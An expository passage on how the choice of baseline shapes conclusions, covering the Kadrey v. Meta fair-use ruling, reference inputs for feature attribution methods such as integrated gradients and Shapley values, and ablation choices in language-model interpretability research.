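Chhabria found it "hard to believe" that a licensing market couldn't develop. He accepted that a single book might be worth too little to negotiate over separately, but he expected developers to license large numbers of books at once. Publishers could acquire the necessary rights from their authors, and would have a reason to do so if developers otherwise had to go without copyrighted books.

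Meta's reply is convincing as an account of 2022 and 2023, when no organisation existed to license these rights collectively. It is less convincing as an argument that the books had no value, because the cost of negotiating can prevent a sale without changing how much the books improve the model.

Buying licences one at a time also doesn't justify pricing every book as if it were the last one bought. In the example, the first book adds about a hundred times as much as the 900th. A book is worth only 0.001 points to a developer who already has the other 899, and Meta had the others because it had copied them without paying. If leave-one-out values set the price, the unpaid copying of each book would lower the price of all the others.

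Meta could fairly respond that free text would have been available anyway. About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Even the first copyrighted book might therefore have added little to what the models could learn from other sources. Meta's tests of whole collections are more direct evidence on that question than its test of a single book.

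### The baseline in the ruling

Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, for reasons that did not depend on what one book is worth. He found that Meta had used the books for a very different purpose from what their authors intended, which favours fair use. The authors' best hope was then to show that the copying harmed the market for their books, which is usually the most important consideration in fair use cases.

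The plaintiffs mainly argued that Meta had cost them licence fees. Chhabria held that such fees don't count when the copying has a new purpose, as Meta's did. Anyone who copies without a licence has failed to pay for one, so counting the missing fee as harm would favour the copyright owner in every case. The long dispute over whether a licensing market existed therefore didn't affect the outcome. His remarks about licensing many books at once came later, when he rejected Meta's warning that a ruling against it would stop the development of language models.

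The plaintiffs also argued that Llama could reproduce text from their books. But neither side's expert got it to produce more than about 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed for the purpose.

Chhabria thought a third argument was much more promising, though the authors had barely made it. A model that learns from copyrighted books may help people produce huge numbers of competing books, which would take sales from human authors. He wrote that a court should measure this harm by comparing the actual world with one in which developers had trained language models without copyrighted books, rather than with one that had no language models at all.

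The choice of baseline could change the verdict. Suppose AI-written books take 30% of romance novel sales, but would have taken 20% if developers had trained their models only on books out of copyright. Compared with a world without language models, the harm is 30% of sales. Compared with a world where models are trained only on books out of copyright, as Chhabria proposes, it is 10%. If only one author's novels are removed from the training data, the harm is close to zero, because the models write almost as well without them.

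A court using the leave-one-out comparison would therefore excuse the copying of each book, even if copying all of them had ruined the market. The legal test partly prevents this, because a court must also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread.

The authors lost because they gave no evidence of how much training on copyrighted books increases the competition they face. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He expected authors with better evidence of market harm to win many such cases.

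In a separate order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled for Meta on the claim that it had illegally removed copyright information from the books, because the court had already found the copying to be fair use. The parties then filed a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2025) ahead of an 11 July conference on the authors' remaining claim, that Meta had passed parts of their books to other users of the file-sharing network while downloading them.

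## Explaining a prediction: the choice of reference input

A developer can train a language model without a particular book, but a bank can't run its credit model without a value for an applicant's income, because the model needs a number in every field. To find out how much the income contributed to a decision, someone has to enter a different income and compare the results, and the answer depends on which income they enter.

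Pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence raise the same problem. Most methods for explaining a single prediction handle it with a reference input that represents the absence of features. They then give each feature an attribution, a number that measures how much the feature contributed to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the reference. The model stays the same, so computing an attribution requires no retraining, unlike computing the value of a training example.

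### Integrated gradients

The simplest measure of a feature's influence is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. The gradient can miss features that matter. Suppose a model's score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the feature's value is 2, small changes have no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would have been 0 if the feature had been 0.

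Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example and propose a method, integrated gradients, that avoids the problem. It starts at a reference input x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x, so that all the features change together at steady rates. A feature's attribution is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the distance the feature has moved:

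IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In practice, an average over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points approximates the integral.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Over each small step along the path, the gradients multiplied by the distances give the change in output, and these changes add up to the total difference. Completeness is the counterpart of the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. The choice of reference therefore affects both the total to be divided and the path that determines the shares.

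A path that changes one feature at a time also satisfies completeness, but it divides the total differently than the straight line does. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values.

Averaging over many paths can achieve the same thing. Baseline Shapley, named in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020), switches the features one at a time from their reference values to their real ones and averages the results over all orders. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is smaller all along the path. Baseline Shapley gives each number half because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues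 call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

### Opposite signs from two references that score zero

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a reference whose score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. Many references can meet this condition and still give contradictory results. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1.

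From the reference (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which averages 0.5 along the path. Multiplying that average by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 0.5.

From the reference (2, 0), x₁ falls from 2 to 1 while x₂ rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ still averages 0.5, but x₁ now changes by −1, so its attribution is −0.5. The gradient for x₂ is the current value of x₁, which averages 1.5, so the attribution of x₂ is 1.5.

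Both references score zero and both pairs of attributions add up to 1, but x₁ gets credit in one comparison and blame in the other. Baseline Shapley gives the same figures, so the straight path doesn't cause the change of sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the same function with the reference (1, 0), which gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1. For any reference (a, 0), the attributions are (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2. By choosing the value of a, someone can therefore give x₁ any amount of credit or blame with a reference that still scores zero.

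All of these answers are valid. Suppose x₁ is a shop's price, x₂ is the number of items it sells, and f is its revenue. Compared with charging 2 and selling nothing, the shop gained revenue by selling an item and lost some by lowering the price. Both the price and the sale added revenue if the comparison is instead with a price of zero and no sales.

Sundararajan and colleagues add a second condition, that the reference should carry no signal. They point out that a slightly altered picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", but with that picture as the reference, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. This condition favours (0, 0) if zero means that a feature is absent. But many features, such as price and blood sugar, have no value that means "absent". A price of zero means that something is free, and a blood sugar level of zero is fatal.

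### Blind spots in images

The first factor in the formula, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero whenever a feature has the same value in the input and the reference, so the feature's attribution is also zero, however the model uses it. With a black reference image, black pixels therefore get no credit, even if the model recognises a killer whale by its black back.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the reference input for object recognition because it contains no objects and the model's score for it is close to zero. They also used a black image for a model that grades diabetic eye disease, and the attributions highlighted a few pixels that appeared to be lesions.

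For skin cancer, a black reference would be a poor choice. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained models on 2,400 photographs to distinguish melanoma from two harmless kinds of skin growth. Black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the darkest parts of a lesion may be the best evidence for the diagnosis, yet a black reference would give them almost no credit. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise instead, starting from pure noise in one version and adding noise to the photograph in another.

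The usual alternatives to black have blind spots of their own:

| Reference | Reason for using it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Shows no objects | Gives black pixels no credit |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | Removes fine detail | Gives little credit to smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes |
| Random noise | Shows nothing recognisable | Gives little credit to pixels that the noise happens to match |
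| Average of the training images | Has typical brightness everywhere | Is often nearly uniform grey, so it gives grey pixels little credit |
| Many real training images, with the attributions averaged | Treats absence as not knowing what the picture shows | Takes more computation and depends on which images are used |

It is hard to test which of these baselines is best. Margeloiu and colleagues judged their results by eye, preferring maps that highlighted the lesion rather than the skin around it. This assumes that the model relies on the same parts of the image as a doctor would. If a model had learned to recognise melanoma from hairs or shadows in the photograph, an accurate map would highlight those instead of the lesion and so look wrong.

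Another common test removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's score falls. But a removed pixel needs a replacement, so whoever runs the test has to choose a reference again. A test that replaces pixels with blurred ones may well favour attributions computed with a blurred reference. Sarpong and Commey list this dependence on the replacement as a weakness of such tests. The score may also fall simply because the damaged picture is unlike anything in the training data.

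Retraining the model on the damaged pictures removes that last problem but creates another when features are redundant. Suppose two features carry the same information and the model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first. But if a researcher removes it and retrains, the new model will use the second and do just as well, so the correct attribution will look wrong.

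Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an effect of altering the image, so they argued for their method from axioms. The axioms narrow the choice of path from the reference to the input, but they apply equally to every reference.

Sarpong and Commey nevertheless call a reference of all zeros "almost always wrong" for images, and prefer a blurred or average image. The melanoma case supports this advice, but it seems too strong for pictures in which darkness is empty background. A grey average image would fail in the same way for a model that had to recognise grey objects.

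### Words and language models

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference in which all these numbers are zero. No word has such an embedding, so the reference isn't a possible sentence. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance.

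They tried it on a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the attributions matched common sense, such as "how many" indicating a number, but one revealed that the model wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A finding like this is useful even if the exact attribution depends on the reference, because a developer can check it by changing the name and running the model again.

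Real words can also serve as references, and they can give very different answers. In the review "the film was not good", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, so the word seems decisive. Replacing it with "never" changes almost nothing, so the word seems unimportant. The first comparison measures the effect of the negation, and the second measures the effect of choosing one negative word over another.

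Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and gradients for the largest models take a lot of computation. It is also unclear whether to credit word fragments, words, longer passages or whole documents.

They recommend a kind of test, developed for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, that avoids some of the difficulties with images. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top. Because the right answer is known in advance, the test could compare references as well as methods. But it only measures how well they detect a planted word, which is probably much simpler than most of what a language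 model uses.

### Explaining decisions about people

Shapley values are a popular way to explain decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment, with a person's features as the players. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several definitions of v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are "present":

- A single reference (Baseline Shapley) fills in the missing features from one reference person.
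- A reference population fills them in from each member of a group in turn and averages the results.
- A conditional expectation averages the model's predictions for people who share the known features with the person in question.

The last of these can credit a feature the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, each person has two features, x and y, and the model's output is y². Nearly everyone has the values (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. The example explains the output for a very rare person with (5, 5), which is 25.

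Under the conditional definition, learning that x is 5 raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25, because the only people with an x of 5 also have a y of 5. Learning y afterwards adds nothing. If y comes first, it gets all the credit instead. Averaging the two orders gives each feature half of 22.5:

| Definition | Credit to x (unused) | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference, (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
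| Reference population | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional expectation | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with real data when they trained a simple model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional method also credited the other seven. The method was also very sensitive to small errors in the data. Adding a tiny amount of noise made every patient's values unique, so any one feature could identify the patient, and all ten received equal credit. Treating nearly equal values as the same reduces this problem, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as the same.

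The argument for the conditional definition is that the other two create people who couldn't exist. If the reference is a 20-year-old and the applicant has worked for 30 years, one comparison will involve a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The model has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which problem is worse. When the features are statistically independent, the conditional definition and the reference population give the same attributions, so the dispute is only about dependent features, which include most personal characteristics.

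The two definitions are useful for different purposes. An auditor checking whether a bank's model uses postcodes should substitute other postcodes, because the conditional method could attribute part of the prediction to the postcode even when the model doesn't use it. Someone who wants to know what a postcode reveals about an applicant's likely score should use the conditional method, even if the postcode is not an input to the model.

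### Compared with whom?

When the reference is a group of people, an explanation of a decision about one person compares that person with the group. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly set out this contrastive view in 2020. Albini, Long and colleagues built on it in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), concluding that the group should depend on the comparison someone wants to make.

The attributions add up to the person's own score minus the group's average score, so their signs can reverse when the group changes. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, gives the example of a student with a B+, whose marks mostly count in their favour when the comparison group is students who failed, and mostly against them when it is students who got an A+. Her other example is a 75-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. If he is compared with the general population, his age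 will probably dominate the explanation. His doctor would learn nothing new from that, so a comparison with other men of his age is more useful.

The choice can affect what a bank tells a rejected applicant. Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting their debt from their income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 60 scores −10 and is rejected. The bank could compare this applicant with its average applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, or with the most similar applicants it accepted, who have an average income of 70 and an average debt of 60:

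| Compared with | Credit to income | Credit to debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | +10 | −40 | −30 |
| Similar accepted applicants | −20 | 0 | −20 |

According to Albini and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, US credit rules require lenders to give the key factors behind automated rejections. Here the key factor is debt under the first comparison and income under the second. Under the first, income even counts in the applicant's favour because it is above average.

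Albini and colleagues prefer the second comparison when the goal is recourse, which means helping a person obtain a different decision. They argue that someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have had accounts for years. Their method, CF-SHAP, uses similar people who received the better decision as the reference population. In tests on three public datasets, using the 100 nearest such people, its attributions gave better guidance for reversing a decision than the alternatives did. Albini and colleagues also designed the measure used in these tests, so the result supports this reference only for recourse.

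An attribution also doesn't show which way to change a feature. Two applicants can have similar attributions for a feature even though one needs to raise it and the other to lower it. CF-SHAP therefore reports whether the accepted group's average for that feature is above or below the applicant's value.

Even for recourse, this reference can mislead. In the example, debt gets no credit because the similar accepted applicants have, on average, the same debt as the rejected applicant. But paying off 20 of the debt would get the loan approved, just as earning 20 more would. An applicant who took the zero to mean that debt doesn't matter would overlook what may be the easier option.

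Sometimes a zero like this is intentional. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. The choice of reference population can also hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature, so an explanation written for recourse is poor evidence in an audit. Pliatsika suggests that auditors looking for systematic bias may need the whole population as the reference, while individuals seeking recourse may need a group of similar people.

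### What attributions can't reveal

A better reference can't fix every problem. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility result for attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley. Linearity extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums of models. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing when predicting how the model would respond to a small change in a feature.

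A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the reference is 0 and the input is 1, and consider two possible models:

F(x) = x  and  G(x) = 3x − 2x²

F and G both equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the attribution to be 1 for both. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises F and lowers G, a difference the attribution doesn't show even though it is correct for both models. Moving the reference closer to 1 would distinguish these two, but for any fixed reference, other pairs of models agree at both points and slope in opposite directions at the input.

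Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no method can be linear, complete and faithful to the model all at once, so methods will inevitably disagree. This summary is a little too broad, because "faithful" can mean many things. An attribution can correctly divide the difference between an input and a reference without being a reliable guide to the effect of small changes to the input. The theorem also doesn't show that attributions always fail. If the model is known to be linear, for example, a positive attribution for an increase in a feature means that a further increase will raise the output.

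Where possible, it is better to test a change directly on the model. A bank that wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant can enter the higher income and see whether the prediction improves. Testing combinations of many features may take many trials, but each trial shows the effect of a change the bank wants to know about.

### Is any reference neutral?

Some researchers still look for a reference that is right for every question. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that an input is neutral when the model gives each of two classes a probability of one half. Such inputs lie on the decision boundary. Their reference is the boundary point closest to the input being explained, chosen from those that resemble the training data.

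The search for boundary points starts from a real example and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the class to which the model currently gives the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches one half. The tests used four synthetic datasets, including 2,500 simulated brain images in which only 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class. All the attributions were positive when the reference was the nearest boundary point, while other references produced a mix of positive and negative attributions.

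The signs are consistent largely because of the geometry, though Morasso and colleagues treat this consistency as evidence that the attributions are reliable. The shortest route from the boundary to the input moves every feature in the direction that favours the predicted class, at least at the start. The method therefore tends to credit every feature that matters, including any that would count against the prediction if the input were compared with ordinary cases.

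An applicant to the same bank with an income of 100 and a debt of 40 scores 60 and gets the loan. Compared with the average applicant, income contributes +60 and debt −20, since this applicant owes more than average. Compared with the nearest boundary point, which has an income of 70 and a debt of 70, income and debt each contribute +30. The applicant could owe more and still get the loan, but most people would be surprised to hear that a debt of 40 counted in the applicant's favour.

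The nearest point also depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in units of $2,000 instead of $1,000, the nearest boundary point would have an income of 88 and a debt of 88, both in thousands of dollars. Income would then contribute 12 and debt 48, although neither the applicant nor the bank's policy had changed. Sundararajan and Najmi say that an attribution should not depend on units. Putting all the features on a common scale first would remove the dependence, but there are several ways to do that, and choosing among them is no more neutral than choosing a reference.

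The proposal also conflicts with the older idea of neutrality. Sundararajan and colleagues want a reference with a score near zero, but a point on the boundary has a score of one half. The model may confidently assign a black photograph to some class even though it looks neutral to a person, and a point on the boundary, where neither class scores higher, may look like an ordinary photograph. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only integrated gradients and only synthetic data, so it is not yet known how well the method works on real cases.

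Some features have a natural reference. The number of times a word appears, for example, can be zero in a real document. But this is specific to the feature and doesn't help in choosing a reference for ages, incomes or pixels.

### Averaging over references

If no single reference is neutral, an obvious response is to average the attributions from many. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this when there is no compelling reason to prefer one reference. Averaging works well against the blind spots in images, because a pixel that matches one training image will differ from most of the others.

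Averaging the attributions from several references can give a different result from using the average reference. For the function x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the references (2, 0) and (0, 2) give attributions of (−0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −0.5), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The average of the two references is (1, 1), the input itself, so using it would give both features zero.

An average reference may also be impossible in the real world. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the average state of the atmosphere or ocean may never occur. A model trained on realistic states could behave unpredictably when given such an average.

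However, averaging the attributions can hide a disagreement between them. With the references (0, 0) and (2, 0), the attributions of x₁ are 0.5 and −0.5, and their average is zero. This average makes x₁ look irrelevant, although it had equal and opposite effects in the two comparisons. Reporting the range as well as the average would reveal the disagreement.

Averaging over references is the right calculation when a person wants a comparison with a particular group, but someone still has to choose the group. A bank could use all its applicants, only those it accepted, or the country's adult population, and each group would give a different average.

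### Letting the question decide

The remaining position is that the question being asked determines the reference. Higgs and colleagues see an advantage in having to choose a reference explicitly, because the choice makes clear what the explanation is about. A weather forecaster might compare today's forecast with the usual weather for the date, with another forecast, or with a different run of the same model. All three comparisons could be useful, but they need not give the same attributions.

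Higgs and colleagues also show that some explanations can be checked once the question is fixed. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for chaotic motion. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate attributions from the physics and compare them with the network's. They had to do this separately for each type of explanation, because the correct attributions differed between types. When integrated gradients and Shapley values used the same average state as the baseline, they gave similar results and ranked the same variable as the most important.

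On this view, attributions are not faulty just because they depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey see a failure only when researchers don't say which reference they used, or when they present the result as the one correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes the reference and, if researchers averaged over many, the distribution they sampled from and the number of samples. Pliatsika proposes attaching to each explanation a card with similar information, including the explanation's intended purpose.

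This position fits the evidence best. It explains why (0, 0) and (2, 0) can both give correct attributions, and why a black image can suit one medical problem but not another. It also allows averaging to answer a question about a group.

Its main weakness is that the person who chooses the question can choose a convenient answer. A bank could truthfully tell the rejected applicant that income was the problem, or that debt was. Disclosing the reference wouldn't necessarily help an applicant who had no way to try another one. Where explanations have legal consequences, a regulator could fix the reference in advance, but Pliatsika notes that there are no rigorous guidelines yet for translating a person's question into technical settings. A rule requiring banks to compare rejected applicants with similar accepted ones would still have to define "similar", and that definition could decide whether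 the letter gives income or debt as the reason.

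## Components of a language model: what replaces the part removed

To find out what one part of a language model does, researchers disable it and see how the output changes, a method called ablation. Later parts of the model still need numbers from the disabled part, just as a credit model needs a value for income, so the researchers have to supply replacements.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Most layers contain several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. Each head and MLP adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total that later layers take as input. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next word.

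### Four replacements

- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the part's output on another prompt, which may be random or may differ from the original in one chosen way.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance on the task.

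Suppose a toy model answers yes/no questions using two heads. Head 1 outputs 5 on every prompt. Head 2 outputs 2 when the right answer is yes and −2 when it is no. The model adds the two outputs, subtracts 5, and answers yes if the result is positive and no if it is negative, so it is always right. If half the answers are yes and the model guesses when the result is zero, its accuracy after each ablation is:

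| Head disabled | Zero | Mean | Output from a prompt with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Head 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Head 1 appears essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model depends on the 5, but the 5 carries no information about the question. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives the general rule that zero ablation removes a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

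The 0% for head 2 is worse than guessing because the other prompt supplies the wrong answer.

### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of a part's information and "spoofing" for the harm from misleading or abnormal information put in its place. Replacing a part's output with its average can cause spoofing. Suppose a part outputs 1 or −1 equally often, and later layers use only the square of that output. The square is always 1, so the part gives them no information. But its average output is 0, and later layers may never have received a square of 0. Mean ablation could therefore break the model, whereas optimal ablation would replace the output with 1 or −1 and do no damage.

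Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with older methods in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" with the right name, Mary. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage the older methods measured for a typical part therefore came from what replaced it.

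Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, at least among methods whose replacement doesn't depend on the prompt, so only the size of the gap between it and those methods is informative. The best constant also depends on the task, and researchers have to find it through separate training.

### Restoring a part instead of removing it

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a related technique, activation patching, which takes three runs:

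1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activity of every part.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one part its saved activity from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris" and the second doesn't, the restored part carries information that matters for the answer.

Removing a part from a clean run is like calculating its leave-one-out value, and restoring it in a corrupted run is like calculating the value it has by itself. The two results can differ when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can supply "Paris", removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back.

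The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a key word with adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with word replacement. On the Mary and John task, restoring the same group of heads recovered the full preference for the right name after a word replacement (1.04, where 1 is normal) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

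Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks later parts of the model. The heads that output the name normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring the earlier heads didn't repair this. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible, and trying different words. Changing only the second "John" missed most of the heads that output the name, while changing the two earlier names revealed all three in almost every test.

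### Backup heads and self-repair

The Mary and John task comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads form a circuit, a set of parts that together perform a task. Three of these heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. To remove a head, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaced its output with the average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They didn't use zero because it is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results.

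When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over their function. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learn to work without them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They disabled whole attention layers by replacing their output with activity from other prompts, and tested this on 1,209 factual prompts. When they disabled middle layers, changes later in the model restored about 70% of the score lost by the model's preferred answer. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from later MLPs, which normally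 lower the preferred answer's score but now lowered it less.

Removing one part at a time therefore understates what that part does. If a layer adds 10 to the right answer's score and later layers make up 7 when it is missing, ablation shows a loss of only 3. The loss would be 10 if researchers held the later layers at their normal activity. Suzy's throw raised the same problem, since it made a difference only if we held fixed that Billy's rock missed the bottle. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Halpern's work on such cases may help decide whether to credit the original layer or the parts that compensate for it.

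Removing one part at a time can also miss the backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three name movers lowers the right name's lead by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. They also prove that any score that measures parts one at a time in the intact model can be the same for a completely dormant backup as for a useless part.

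Their solution is to measure the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers, and to look for heads whose effect grows. This ranked a backup head above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method depends on already knowing which heads to remove first.

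### Repair or counterweight?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is mostly an illusion, because some later parts act as counterweights that always oppose a fixed proportion of the signal they receive. If a head adds 10 and a counterweight subtracts 7, the net contribution is 3. Removing the head also removes the 7, so the loss is 3. A backup could produce the same loss, but here no part has changed how it works.

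Ahmad and colleagues found that responses followed this kind of straight-line rule in 68 of the 81 activity directions they studied across Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach also followed it. The theory fits the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues described. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both patterns in Pythia-410M, a small research model. As ten heads were removed one by one, suppression by later heads fell almost to zero, while the net contribution from backups rose.

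The distinction matters when removing several parts at once. In the example, removing the head and its backup would reduce performance by 10, but removing the head and its counterweight would reduce it by only 3.

Parts can also share work without any repair. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that make models answer from prior knowledge instead of from what an image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, disabling a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, disabling any single head was not enough to change them. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Disabling single heads still reduced the lead of the prior-knowledge answer, so a test that counted only changed answers would have missed their contributions.

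### One circuit, many scores

To test a proposed circuit, researchers often keep it and ablate the rest of the model. The circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's performance that remains, which was 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores above 100% and below 0%. They varied what replaced the ablated part, whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether they did so at every word. A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, and a negative score means it favors the wrong one.

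Another circuit, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, got none of the answers right under resampling. Guessing would get a third right, and the model also got a third right when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model. The replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so resampling supplied a wrong answer, as it did for head 2.

Miller and colleagues also found a real counterpart to head 1 in a tiny model whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than trained. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every prompt. This connection is essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three had seemed to fail. When tested against the resampling circuit, with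 two of the methods adapted to work on connections, all three scored perfectly.

Optimal ablation makes circuits that people found by hand look better. For the Mary and John task, Li and Janson's automatic search found smaller circuits that did 84–85% less damage than the hand-found one under the older replacements. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, which is reasonable if careful study by hand had already found most of the important parts.

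### Results on newer models

In more recent studies, the choice of replacement often makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits for six tasks from five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with two to four billion parameters. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the losses in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. The correlation was lower for circuits of individual neurons, at 0.80 to 0.86.

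*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were most important for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when averages did, a difference within the variation between samples of problems. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that make a model add one to the answer of every sum, and found that all three kinds of ablation it tried eliminated the behaviour.

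These results are consistent with those of Miller and colleagues. The newer studies removed very important parts, which does serious damage with almost any replacement. A faithfulness test keeps the parts being studied and replaces nearly everything else in the model, so many small disturbances can add up. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) supports this explanation. Its selected heads still mattered when the researchers switched from mean to zero ablation, but scores for keeping only those heads became more variable.

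Getting similar results from different replacements also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani studied circuits of attention heads and MLPs, and found that removing another task's circuit often hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points.

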